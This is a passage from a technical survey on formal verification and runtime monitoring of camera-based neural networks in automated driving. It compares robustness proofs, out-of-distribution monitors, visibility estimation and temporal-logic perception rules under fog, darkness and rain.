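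The mixed-trained arterial network, for example, was certified for low sun although the car used its entire lane budget, but not for night, when the car used less than half. This is partly because the proof covers only how far the steering shifts from its clear-weather output. It leaves out any error the network already makes in clear weather, and on this road the car strayed 0.40 m in clear conditions.

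The researchers also fitted one constant, T = 1.85 seconds, to the steering shifts at which highway laps began to leave the lane. The perfect agreement on the highway is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although every highway verdict stays the same over a fairly wide range of values for T. The arterial is a fairer test because they reused T there unchanged. The proofs agreed with the laps in four of six cases there.

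The arterial numbers are also more sensitive to T, because the ratio of shift to tolerance grows with T². At T = 1.84 seconds, the fog peak of 1.01 would drop just below 1. At 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time to a surprise, the sequences that reached 1.18 and 1.21 would reach only about 0.78 and 0.80. The low-sun peak would fall from 1.87 to 1.23, still above 1, so the low-sun result is the stronger finding.

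The tolerance also depends on speed. At 100 km/h, the same formula gives a tolerance almost ten times smaller. A certificate at 20 mph therefore provides little reassurance about motorway driving, even on the same road.

A good result on one road doesn't carry over to another either. The researchers made sixteen more mixed-trained networks for the arterial and drove 83 laps with a stricter pass mark, and none of the networks passed. Extra neurons and a different input resolution didn't explain the difficulty, so the remaining explanation was the road itself. Its tightest corners have a radius of 22 to 27 m, compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway.

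The study excludes rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time, so two fixed images cannot define it. It also excludes combinations of conditions, although Vassilev and colleagues found that detection confidence varied most when dense fog coincided with darkness. A second parameter could add such combinations, but the set would then be a square instead of a line, and dividing each side into 16 sub-intervals would make 256 pieces per camera position instead of 16.

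### Haze formulas and learned images

*DeepCert* does not need paired images because it simulates weather effects with formulas. To add haze, it replaces each pixel x with (1 − ε)x + εC, where C is the haze colour and ε ranges from 0 to 1. Other formulas change the contrast, to imitate strong light, or blur the image, to imitate water or grease on the lens.

Paterson and colleagues used all three in ordinary tests of six traffic-sign networks. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, became less accurate than a similar one when ε exceeded about 0.7. Another network handled haze fairly well but contrast changes poorly. The researchers suggest that a car that can measure haze might switch networks as the haze thickens.

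The proofs cover only haze, and only small, less accurate networks. Haze is easier for a solver to handle because each pixel value changes linearly with ε, whereas the contrast formula divides by 1 − ε and the blur weights follow a bell curve.

Uniform haze is a much better model of fog for a cropped traffic sign than for a whole street, because all parts of the sign are about equally far away, while in a street distant objects fade first. For a sign, Koschmieder's equation reduces to the same formula, with ε = 1 − e^(−βd), so intermediate blends are close to real intermediate fog. If the network can recognize a sign up to ε = 0.62, it can recognize that sign from up to about 49 m away in fog with β = 0.02, if we ignore that a distant sign also covers fewer pixels.

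In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use a neural network to learn the set of images to verify. Their method, SEVIN, trains an encoder to compress each 80 × 64 greyscale image into eight numbers and a decoder to rebuild the image from them. They attach the decoder to the front of a steering network, so that the combined network turns eight numbers into a steering command. They mark out regions of this eight-dimensional space, such as the region for right-hand bends, and use a verifier to bound the steering command in each. Training on brightened, darkened or blurred images extends the regions to those conditions.

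They checked five requirements, two about steering in the correct direction and three about staying within a narrower range. Both steering networks, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, met all five on unaltered images. With brightness between 80% and 120% of normal, NvidiaNet failed one. ResNet18 met all five at 60% to 140% but failed two at 50% to 150%, including one about the direction of steering. The direction proofs for altered brightness took well under a second each, compared with three to five seconds when the verifier worked directly on pixels.

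SEVIN can cover views that nobody recorded, whereas the blends in the CARLA study cover only recorded camera positions. However, SEVIN's proof applies to the decoder's images, not the camera's. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost the same way on both, and aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure the difference on recorded images but not on all the others in a region. If the decoder smooths away a worn lane marking, for example, the proof does not cover the network's reaction to it. Parameshwaran and Wang tested only brightness and blur, so SEVIN has not yet been shown to handle fog.

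### How large a network can be

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives verification tools a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample or run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several networks far larger than those in the CARLA study.

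The winner, α,β-CROWN, extends CROWN with a more elaborate search. It proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2, each requiring that at least one box still identify the object correctly after small pixel changes. For three traffic-sign networks of 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, it proved none of 45 properties and refuted 36 by finding small pixel changes that made the networks misread signs. Most of the proofs therefore failed because of flaws in the networks rather than limits of the tool.

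Transformers, a newer type of network, are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties on two miniature vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but ten of its answers elsewhere in the competition were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Verifiers can have bugs, so a safety case that relies on a proof should also include evidence that the tool is sound.

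Carmakers seldom publish the sizes of their perception networks, so the remaining gap is hard to measure, but image sizes give some idea of it. The cut-down YOLOv2 takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, while even the modest 640 × 480 camera in the CARLA study records more than a hundred times as many pixels. A production network may also combine several cameras and successive frames. Depth adds to the difficulty. Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks gave bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as shallower ones with the same number of neurons.

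The difficulty of a proof depends less on parameter count than on how many neurons can switch on or off within the input set and how many numbers describe that set. For example, one group of competition networks has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, from which the networks generate and check pictures of a car ahead. The winner solved 20 of the group's 21 problems. Proofs over a one-parameter weather family might therefore scale well beyond 101,888 ReLUs, but Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark for fog or darkness that would test this.

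For still larger networks, some researchers accept a weaker guarantee. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *NNV3* that the computation needed for an exact analysis can grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, which makes it infeasible for large segmentation networks (those that classify every pixel). Their tool can instead sample inputs, run the network on them and compute an output range that holds with a stated probability. The time this takes depends only on how long the network takes to run, so the method works for networks of any design.

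That probability applies only to new inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. If the samples show light fog, it doesn't apply in dense fog. An exact proof has a similar limit because it covers only the images in its set. The car needs a separate check as it drives to determine whether the current image is in that set.

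## How can a monitor recognise an unfamiliar image?

A monitor can compare each image, or the perception network's response to it, with a record of the training images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested several such monitors on road images. The best detected every image with dense synthetic fog but missed about a third of those with thin fog or real rain. A monitor based on the network's own confidence missed 90% of the images even in dense fog.

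*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by the data they use: the input image, the network's internal activations or its output. All the methods below can work on a single frame.

Researchers usually test a monitor on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A more practical measure, which this section calls the miss rate, is the share of unfamiliar images that trigger no alarm when the threshold is set so that 5% of familiar images trigger a false one. The miss rate does not measure how often the network misses pedestrians, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly.

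### Monitors that use the input image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. If it has learned only from familiar images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt image (the reconstruction error) and raises an alarm when this error is large.

Goyal, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving*, ran a variational autoencoder alongside a network that estimates depth from camera images. The autoencoder reconstructs each image and also estimates how probable the image is. They used fog and rain as the unfamiliar conditions. Reconstruction error did not reliably separate familiar from unfamiliar images across the scenarios.

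A monitor that relies on reconstruction error may fail in fog, because fog removes detail and a smooth image is easy to rebuild. If fog leaves 37% of the contrast and the autoencoder's errors shrink in proportion, the squared error falls to 0.37², or about 14%, of its value in clear air. The monitor then rates the foggy image as more familiar than a clear one.

Two other scores worked better in the same study. Likelihood regret measures how much more probable an image becomes under the trained autoencoder after the encoder adapts to that one image. A large gain suggests that training had not prepared the encoder for such an image. Smooth images get a high probability before and after adaptation, so their advantage largely cancels out. However, adapting the encoder to every frame takes a lot of computation for a camera that delivers ten frames per second. The other score, SSD, uses image features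 learned without labels and measures how far a new image's features lie from the familiar ones. Both scores detected the changes fairly well and rose with the depth network's errors.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) returns to reconstruction error but rebuilds the image from the depth network's own features. The error then depends on what the depth network extracted from the image, which a separate autoencoder cannot measure.

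By 2025, researchers could replace the small autoencoder with a vision foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge image collection. Keser and colleagues ran several of these models on the perception network's training images. Each model turned an image into a list of 512 to 1,536 numbers, which gives the image a position in a feature space. The researchers then estimated how densely the training images fill each part of that space, so that a new image in a sparse part triggers an alarm. The density estimate that worked best was usually a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes the training features into a standard bell curve, where density is easy to calculate.

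The table gives miss rates for three foundation models combined with a normalizing flow. Grounding DINO is an object detector that can take text prompts, CLIP was trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 was trained on images alone. The real images come from ACDC.

| Condition | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin synthetic fog | 36% | 48% | 83% |
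| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 10% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 35% | 80% |
| Synthetic rain, drops on lens | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Real fog | 8% | 7% | 46% |
| Real night | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| Real rain | 35% | 25% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 5% | 28% |

Real rain was much harder to detect than synthetic rain. Keser and colleagues point out that the synthetic images show drops on the lens, while the ACDC images show only rain in the scene. Failing to detect real rain may do little harm, because the clear-weather network in Shapiro and colleagues' tests did not lose accuracy on ACDC's rain images. It did lose accuracy on the night images, but Grounding DINO missed only 2% of night images.

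These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers tried several versions of each model and reported the two with the lowest miss rates, so miss rates might be higher in conditions outside the test.

The large training collection also explains less of the success than it seems to. With the same ResNet-50 design and a normalizing flow, features learned from ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs, reached an AUROC of 0.93 in dense synthetic fog, compared with 0.86 for CLIP's features. CLIP did better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

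An input monitor of this kind works without access to the perception network, which helps a carmaker that buys the network from a supplier. The monitor needs the training images, or at least a sample of them, and enough computing power to run a second large network on every frame.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong in fog

The cheapest monitor uses the probabilities that the network already outputs. A classifier gives each class i a raw score xᵢ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

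pᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …)

For example, raw scores of 4 for road, 1 for pavement and 0 for pedestrian give probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A monitor can raise an alarm when the highest probability is low. It can also use the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches 1.10 when three classes are equally likely. In this example the entropy is 0.27, so the network appears quite certain.

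Softmax scores the known classes only relative to one another, and none of them covers an image too foggy to classify. If fog hides a pedestrian, the remaining grey patch may resemble road much more than a person, so softmax assigns road a probability of 93.6%. Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because it doesn't penalise high confidence on unfamiliar images.

In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

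The same weakness appeared on road images when Keser and colleagues monitored a segmentation network trained on clear-weather images. In dense synthetic fog, entropy had an AUROC of 0.64. The energy score, which uses the raw scores before softmax, had an AUROC of 0.49 and missed 99% of the foggy images.

One proposed remedy is to divide the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 3, the probabilities in the example become 61%, 23% and 16%. In the tutorial's experiment, the remedy made the digits much easier to separate from the clothing. The improvement did not carry over to driving, where ODIN, which combines temperature with a small adjustment to the image, had an AUROC of only 0.59 in dense synthetic fog.

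An ensemble runs several separately trained networks on the same image, and the monitor raises an alarm when they disagree. Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with one network by running it repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random. If a pedestrian's score varies from 0.2 to 0.9 between runs, the detection is unreliable. A common objection to both methods is the computation they require. With dropout, twenty runs per frame would mean 200 runs per second for a camera that records ten frames per second. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023), from the car-parts supplier ZF, likewise treats a segmentation network's output as a probability distribution, so that a change of domain does not go unnoticed.

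Disagreement between networks is useful only if they fail differently, and Vassilev and colleagues' five detectors did not do so in the real car. In a simulated run with heavy rain and a partly hidden stop sign, however, the detectors' confidence varied widely, and a monitor could have used that variation.

A monitor can check the score of every box an object detector draws, but a pedestrian the detector misses has no box and therefore no score to check.

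### On/off patterns

Activation monitors store the network's internal response to its training images. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) introduced a simple version for ReLU networks in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*. After training, engineers choose a layer near the output and run the training images through the network again. For each image, they record 1 for every neuron in that layer with a positive output and 0 for the others. A layer with five neurons might produce 10110.

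The monitor keeps a separate list of patterns for each class, built only from images the network classified correctly. While the car drives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor checks whether the current pattern is on that class's list.

Exact matching is too strict, because even 21 neurons can form about two million patterns. The method therefore also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions, a number called the Hamming distance. If 10110 is stored and the margin is 1, the monitor also accepts 10100.

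A stop-sign monitor was tested on images like those in the training set, with no change of weather. Without a margin, it flagged 32.92% of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.13% of those. With a margin of 3, it flagged 4.58%, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images, which would mean that alarms fell from 79 to 11 while detected errors fell only from 8 to 6. The margin clearly reduced false alarms, but the 54.54% figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 11 alarms.

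The original software stores the patterns as a decision graph, which becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a newer version that stores them as plain arrays and compares them in parallel on a graphics chip.

### A box around two neurons

On/off patterns ignore how strongly each neuron responded. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record the range of each neuron's activation instead. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that three training images of pedestrians produce these activations:

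(0.2, 1.0), (0.5, 1.4), (0.4, 1.1)

The first neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 1.0 to 1.4. Together, the two ranges form the box [0.2, 0.5] × [1.0, 1.4].

A new image that the network classifies as a pedestrian produces (0.45, 1.7). The monitor flags it because 1.7 is above 1.4. An on/off monitor would have accepted it, since both neurons are positive in all four images.

Another image produces (0.25, 1.35). The monitor accepts it because the point lies inside the box, although no training image produced values close to these. In the training data, a low first value came with a low second value. The box does not record that connection, so the monitor treats its empty upper-left corner as familiar.

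Several smaller boxes can leave the empty corner out. Henzinger and colleagues first group similar training points and then draw a box around each group. Here, (0.2, 1.0) and (0.4, 1.1) form one group and (0.5, 1.4) forms the other. A box around a single point has no width, so the monitor needs a small buffer. With a buffer of 0.05 on every side, the boxes are:

[0.15, 0.45] × [0.95, 1.15]

[0.45, 0.55] × [1.35, 1.45]

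The point (0.25, 1.35) is now outside both boxes and triggers an alarm. A harmless image at (0.35, 1.25), between the groups, would also trigger an alarm, although the single large box accepted it. Using more boxes therefore requires more training images to fill them.

An older way to handle the empty corner is the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure of how far a point is from the average training point, adjusted for how the neurons vary together. In this example, each training point is 1.4 units from the average, while (0.25, 1.35) is 4.3 units away and (0.45, 1.7) is 5.6. A threshold of 3 would flag both. In practice, three training points are far too few to estimate this distance reliably. The method works best when the training points form a single bell-shaped cloud, which real activations often don't.

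Boxes need no such assumption, and they offer a modest guarantee that no image used to build the monitor can trigger an alarm. An alarm proves that the activations lie outside the boxes for the predicted class. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that an image is familiar, because its activations may fall in an empty corner of a box, where none were recorded.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their boxes on digits, clothing, small photographs and traffic signs. They trained each network on some of the classes and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar images. The monitor took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, even when it checked several layers. In one test with five known and five unknown digits, making the boxes 9% larger removed all false alarms, but larger boxes also let more unfamiliar images through.

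More elaborate shapes were not worth the extra computation. Octagons, which cut off the corners of a box, took 121 seconds to build or run, compared with 2 seconds for boxes in four layers, and detected fewer unfamiliar digits. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also chose boxes after preliminary tests of other shapes, partly because of the computation those shapes require.

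### Stopping false alarms from tiny changes

A monitor's box can be so tight that a familiar scene falls outside it after a slight change in daylight. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem on a laboratory race track, where enlarging the monitor with extra validation images did not solve it.

Cheng's solution uses bound propagation while building the monitor. For each training image, it computes the range of activations the network could produce if every pixel changed by up to a small amount Δ. The box must then contain the whole range instead of a single point.

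In the two-neuron example, suppose such changes can move the first activation by at most 0.03 and the second by at most 0.08. The training point (0.2, 1.0) becomes the range [0.17, 0.23] × [0.92, 1.08]. Doing the same for the other two points widens the original box to [0.17, 0.53] × [0.92, 1.48]. Any image within Δ of a training image now falls inside the box, so it cannot trigger an alarm.

The network on the race track turned camera images into waypoints, the positions the vehicle should drive through. The ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal frames, and the robust one on 0.125%. At ten frames per second, the average rate drops from one false alarm every 16 seconds to one every 80, which is still far too often to stop a car each time. Cheng reports that the robust monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as well as the ordinary one, but gives no detection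 rates.

The guarantee covers images whose pixel values lie within a distance Δ of a training image, which includes slight noise or lighting changes but not fog. A larger Δ would cover more, but the boxes would grow and the monitor would accept more unfamiliar images. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm.

### Monitoring each detected object

A street scene contains many objects, and an unusual one may barely affect an average over the whole image. Wu and colleagues' Box Abstraction Monitors (BAM, 2024) therefore check each object a detector finds. Schotschneider and colleagues describe the method as a set of boxes around the activations of the detector's fully connected layers. They report strong results on the driving datasets KITTI and BDD100K with very little extra computation.

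BAM checks only the objects that the detector finds, so it cannot flag a pedestrian that the detector misses. A monitor for lidar detectors by Yatbaz and colleagues (2024), which the same survey covers, uses activations for the whole scene to look for missed objects. It performed better when it used early layers of the network instead of only the last ones.

In November 2026, Lee, Park and Kang, in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, showed that a detected object's size and position also affect how unfamiliar it seems. The boxes in the title are the rectangles a detector draws on the image, not ranges of activations. They tested a distance-based monitor on BDD100K with one threshold for all objects, set for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate varied from 0% to 36.6% between groups of objects, and exceeded 5% by the most for small objects and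 objects cut off by the edge of the image. In traffic, these are often distant pedestrians and cars just entering the view.

The PLUM method compares each detected object only with familiar objects that are similar in size and match it in whether they touch the image edge. This narrowed the range of false-alarm rates to between 2.6% and 5.8%. The average AUROC for detecting unknown objects rose from 0.944 to 0.963.

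PLUM also differs from earlier monitors in its choice of layer. Henzinger and colleagues and the 2018 on/off method both monitor layers near the output, because those layers represent high-level features. Lee and colleagues argue that these late layers may discard information that isn't needed to tell the known classes apart, including signs that an object is unknown. On BDD100K, PLUM's AUROC was 0.963 with the last general-purpose layers and 0.866 with a fully connected layer close to the output.

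*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the activation boxes' yes-or-no verdict with a graded score, which either counts the activations outside the nearest box or adds up how far outside they are. With the original two-neuron box, the point (0.45, 1.7) has one activation outside, by 0.3, while (0.51, 1.41) has two outside, by 0.01 each. The second point is stranger by count, but the first is much stranger by total distance. Engineers can adjust the threshold for a graded score without rebuilding the boxes.

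The method also uses many more boxes and takes simple summaries from several layers, such as the share of image positions where a feature is active. On ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, its best version detected very different images with an AUROC of 0.951. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.743, and SCALE, which adjusts activations before computing a confidence score, scored 0.965.

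### New classes and new weather

Most of these results come from tests with new kinds of objects or different image collections. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitoring methods and the events each detects. Fog and rain appear only in the entry for the depth-estimation study by Goyal and colleagues. Yahiaoui and colleagues label some of their tests "covariate shift", but the unfamiliar images show things like house numbers, textures and plants.

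A monitor designed to detect new classes may be meant to ignore fog. Lee and colleagues count an object as familiar whenever it belongs to a known class, so a pedestrian in dense fog is familiar and an alarm would be false. This definition is sensible for detecting an unknown animal on the road, but a carmaker that wants a fog alarm needs a different test.

The same monitor can also perform very differently on unfamiliar objects and on weather. In Keser and colleagues' tests, GradNorm, an older method that measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the network's weights, had an AUROC of 0.98 in dense synthetic fog. Its AUROC was only 0.45 for unfamiliar objects inserted into clear images, slightly worse than guessing. Choosing a monitor by its score on new objects would therefore have ruled out one of the best fog detectors in the comparison.

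The choice of layers may also matter. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, adding earlier layers raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 for very different images but lowered it from 0.796 to 0.771 for similar photographs of new classes. Early layers respond to edges, colours and fine texture, all of which fog changes, so they are a reasonable place to look for signs of weather, though the study did not test this directly.

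Schotschneider and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of monitor, since no single kind covers every risk. That is plausible for a car that has to detect both fog and unknown objects, but combining monitors does not always help. Henzinger and colleagues tried adding a softmax threshold to their boxes, and no version they tried improved on the boxes alone.

A test with real weather can still be misleading if the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different places. Keser and colleagues' best monitors detected almost every image from an Indian driving dataset after learning from German streets, but the roads, vehicles and cameras all differed. Lee and colleagues checked for this problem by running PLUM on patches of background that contained no object. In one pair of datasets, PLUM still distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 0.735, so part of its success there came from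 the style of the photographs. The synthetic fog test avoids this problem because it adds fog to the same kind of German street images, taken with the same cameras. The ACDC test reduces it by including ACDC's own clear-weather images among the familiar ones, so its miss rates of 8% in fog and 2% at night are the more convincing evidence for real roads.

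## How can perception be checked against written rules?

Engineers can write rules for the weather in which the car may operate and for how detected objects may behave, and a monitor can check these rules during the drive. These checks don't need a record of the training data, unlike monitors that look for unfamiliar images. They can also be fast. One monitor from 2021 checked a rule on ten objects in less than a millisecond. However, the checks rely on the car's own measurements, so they won't catch the error if every sensor misses a pedestrian in permitted weather.

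### Measuring visibility, rain, light and road state

According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), most researchers represent the operational design domain (ODD) as a space with one axis for each condition. The current conditions are a point in that space, and the monitor checks whether the point lies inside the declared limits. One limit may depend on another. For example, a car that needs 51 metres to stop on a wet road at 48 km/h should not drive that fast if it can see only 50 metres ahead.

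The standard definition of visibility is the distance V at which an object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast. Koschmieder's equation gives V = −ln(0.05)/β, or about 3/β, so fog with β = 0.02 has a visibility of 150 metres. *FogDrive* uses this definition for its light, moderate and dense fog, which have visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

To measure β, the car has to observe the same object at several known distances. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (Ding, Mota and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a stereo camera, which measures distance by comparing two views. Mapping software follows landmarks such as tree trunks from frame to frame and records each one's apparent brightness at each distance. In fog, a dark trunk looks darker as the car approaches. The method then fits β and the fog's brightness to all the landmarks together, and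 updates both values once the car has moved at least five metres.

On three synthetic datasets with visibilities of 30 to 80 metres, the typical (root-mean-square) error in β was 9%, 11% and 21%. Errors in real fog are probably larger, because the researchers generated the synthetic fog with the same equation that the method assumes. They also recorded more than 40 minutes of driving in real fog, but without measurements of the true visibility, they could show only that the estimates separated thin from thick fog and followed visible changes in density. The method covers daytime fog, but not rain or snow, whose particles are too unevenly spread for the equation.

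Many cars already have a rain sensor that shines infrared light into the windscreen and measures how much reflects back. It responds to water on the glass, so spray from a lorry can register as rain. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) instead estimates how well each sensor is working. It feeds lidar, camera and radar data through a tree of fuzzy rules, which use degrees such as "fairly dense" rather than yes or no. In its test drives, the radar kept detecting the other vehicle even in heavy rain.

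Light is easier to determine than weather. The time and the car's position give the height and direction of the sun, and the camera's exposure settings indicate how bright the scene is, including in tunnels.

Road state is harder to measure than any of these. *RoadFormer* (2025) classifies camera images of the surface as dry, wet, water, snow or ice. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (2026) uses signals that ordinary cars already produce while cruising. Grip is difficult to judge while cruising because the tyres transmit little force until the driver brakes or turns.

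*Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a classifier that combined roadside camera images with weather data and was right 81.5% of the time on cameras it had not been trained on. A classifier using a car's camera could be more or less accurate, because that camera moves and has a different view. Some mistakes also matter far more than others. Calling a wet road dry, for example, would halve the stopping distance the car plans for at 48 km/h.

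### How a wrong estimate hides an ODD exit

Suppose an ODD requires 70 metres of visibility and the true visibility is 60. If the car underestimates β by 20%, it calculates 60/0.8 = 75 metres and keeps driving. The maker could require an estimate of at least 87.5 metres to allow for errors of this size, but the car would then raise alarms in some fog it is allowed to drive in.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines a similar case for automated trucks whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The truck must measure the snowfall correctly, recognise that the value lies outside the ODD, and start a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. The truck will keep driving if it mistakes heavy snow for light snow, even if the other two steps work perfectly. The paper proposes tracking the share of snowfall that the truck fails to detect. To calculate this share, the operator needs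 a separate measurement of the snowfall, such as data from weather stations.

The measurement can fail in the conditions that matter most. In one simulated town with 30 metres of visibility, Ding and colleagues' mapping software lost track of its landmarks and produced no estimate. A monitor should therefore treat a missing estimate as a possible ODD exit, not as a sign of clear air.

Even a correct measurement helps only if the limit is in the right place, and Dario and colleagues also note that the ODD may not match the network's training data. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore derives an ODD from the detector's own results. Its method uses a training dataset to learn the conditions in which the detector works reliably, and expresses them in a form that people can read. It cannot learn these conditions for weather that is missing from the dataset.

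A monitor can also predict whether the vehicle is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD). *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes a monitor that predicts the ODD variables several steps ahead and calculates the probability that they will leave the permitted range. The monitor issues a standard warning above one threshold and a critical warning above a higher one. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that such monitoring can restrict the vehicle before its normal driving becomes unsafe. Prediction should work better for gradual changes, such as dusk, than for sudden ones, such as a fog bank behind a hill.

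### Writing a rule about a pedestrian

Rules about the network's output usually concern several frames, so researchers write them in temporal logic. Its main operators are always (□), eventually (◇), next (○) and until (U). Each has a past-time counterpart. For example, "once" means that something was true at an earlier moment. An interval limits the time an operator covers, so □[0, 0.5 s] means "at every moment over the next half second". The symbol ∀ means "for every object".

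Take the rule that a pedestrian tracked within 30 metres must not vanish for the next 0.5 seconds unless hidden or out of view:

□ ∀p: near(p) → □[0, 0.5 s] (tracked(p) ∨ hidden(p) ∨ outside(p))

The arrow means "if … then" and ∨ means "or". Here near(p) is true when p is a pedestrian tracked within 30 metres. We count a pedestrian as tracked if the confidence is at least 0.5, and as hidden if another object covers at least half of the place where the pedestrian should be.

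The table shows an invented trace from a car driving at 50 km/h in fog. The pedestrian stays in the middle of the picture, so we can ignore outside(p).

| Time | Distance | Confidence | Share covered | Tracked or hidden? | Graded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 31.0 m | 0.90 | 0 | rule not yet active | – |
| 0.1 s | 29.6 m | 0.84 | 0 | yes | 0.34 |
| 0.2 s | 28.2 m | 0.61 | 0 | yes | 0.11 |
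| 0.3 s | no track | 0 | 0.10 | no | −0.40 |
| 0.4 s | no track | 0 | 0.10 | no | −0.40 |
| 0.5 s | 24.0 m | 0.66 | 0 | yes | 0.16 |
| 0.6 s | 22.6 m | 0.71 | 0 | yes | 0.21 |

The pedestrian comes within 30 metres at 0.1 seconds, so the rule applies until 0.6 seconds. At 0.3 seconds the track is gone although nothing hides the pedestrian, which breaks the rule. The track's return at 0.5 seconds doesn't undo the violation.

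The rule refers to the future, but a monitor can check an equivalent rule about the past: any pedestrian who was near at some point in the last 0.5 seconds must now be tracked, hidden or out of view. With this version, the monitor can reach a verdict in every frame.

The last column gives the robustness, a graded value that shows how narrowly a rule holds or fails. The calculation replaces each measurement with its distance from its threshold, so a confidence of 0.84 becomes 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34. "Or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" takes the smaller. "Always" takes the lowest value in the window, and "eventually" takes the highest. The value for this window is therefore −0.40, and any negative value means a violation.

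If a van had covered 90% of the pedestrian's position at 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, both frames would score 0.40 and the whole window 0.11, so the rule would hold. The graded value also gives an early hint of a violation, because it drops from 0.34 to 0.11 while the pedestrian is still tracked. It needs careful scaling when a rule combines confidence with distance, because a shortfall of 0.4 in confidence means something different from a shortfall of 0.4 metres.

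The check also depends on the tracker, the software that gives each object an identity number and follows it between frames. If the pedestrian reappears and the tracker assigns a new number, the monitor wrongly reports a disappearance.

### PerceMon and spatio-temporal perception logic

Older temporal logics handle a fixed set of signals, such as speed and brake pressure, but the number of objects in a street keeps changing. Balakrishnan and colleagues built the monitor PerceMon for a logic that can refer to every object in a frame, along with its class, confidence and bounding box. They connected it to the CARLA simulator, an object detector and a tracker. Their two simulated scenes showed a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepping out.

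One rule required that any object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the edge of the image, also appear in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7. The other required an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. With two objects, each check took about 7 microseconds. With ten, the checks took 540 and 630 microseconds, which is negligible at ten frames per second, but the time rises steeply as objects are added. Balakrishnan and colleagues report these times but not how many failures the rules caught.

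The first rule can miss detection failures in fog. It checks objects in the current frame against earlier frames, so a pedestrian who disappears from the detections and never returns doesn't trigger a violation. The rule also applies only above a confidence of 0.8. In steady fog the detector may never reach that confidence for any pedestrian, and the monitor then reports no violation because it has nothing to check.

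Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues developed a richer language for checking recordings, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022). They cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which sensors on an Uber test vehicle detected the pedestrian, but the software kept changing her class and so could not predict her path. One of their rules requires the system to assign each new object a class within a second and then keep it. In a six-frame extract from the KITTI dataset, a detector breaks this rule by reclassifying a cyclist as a pedestrian.

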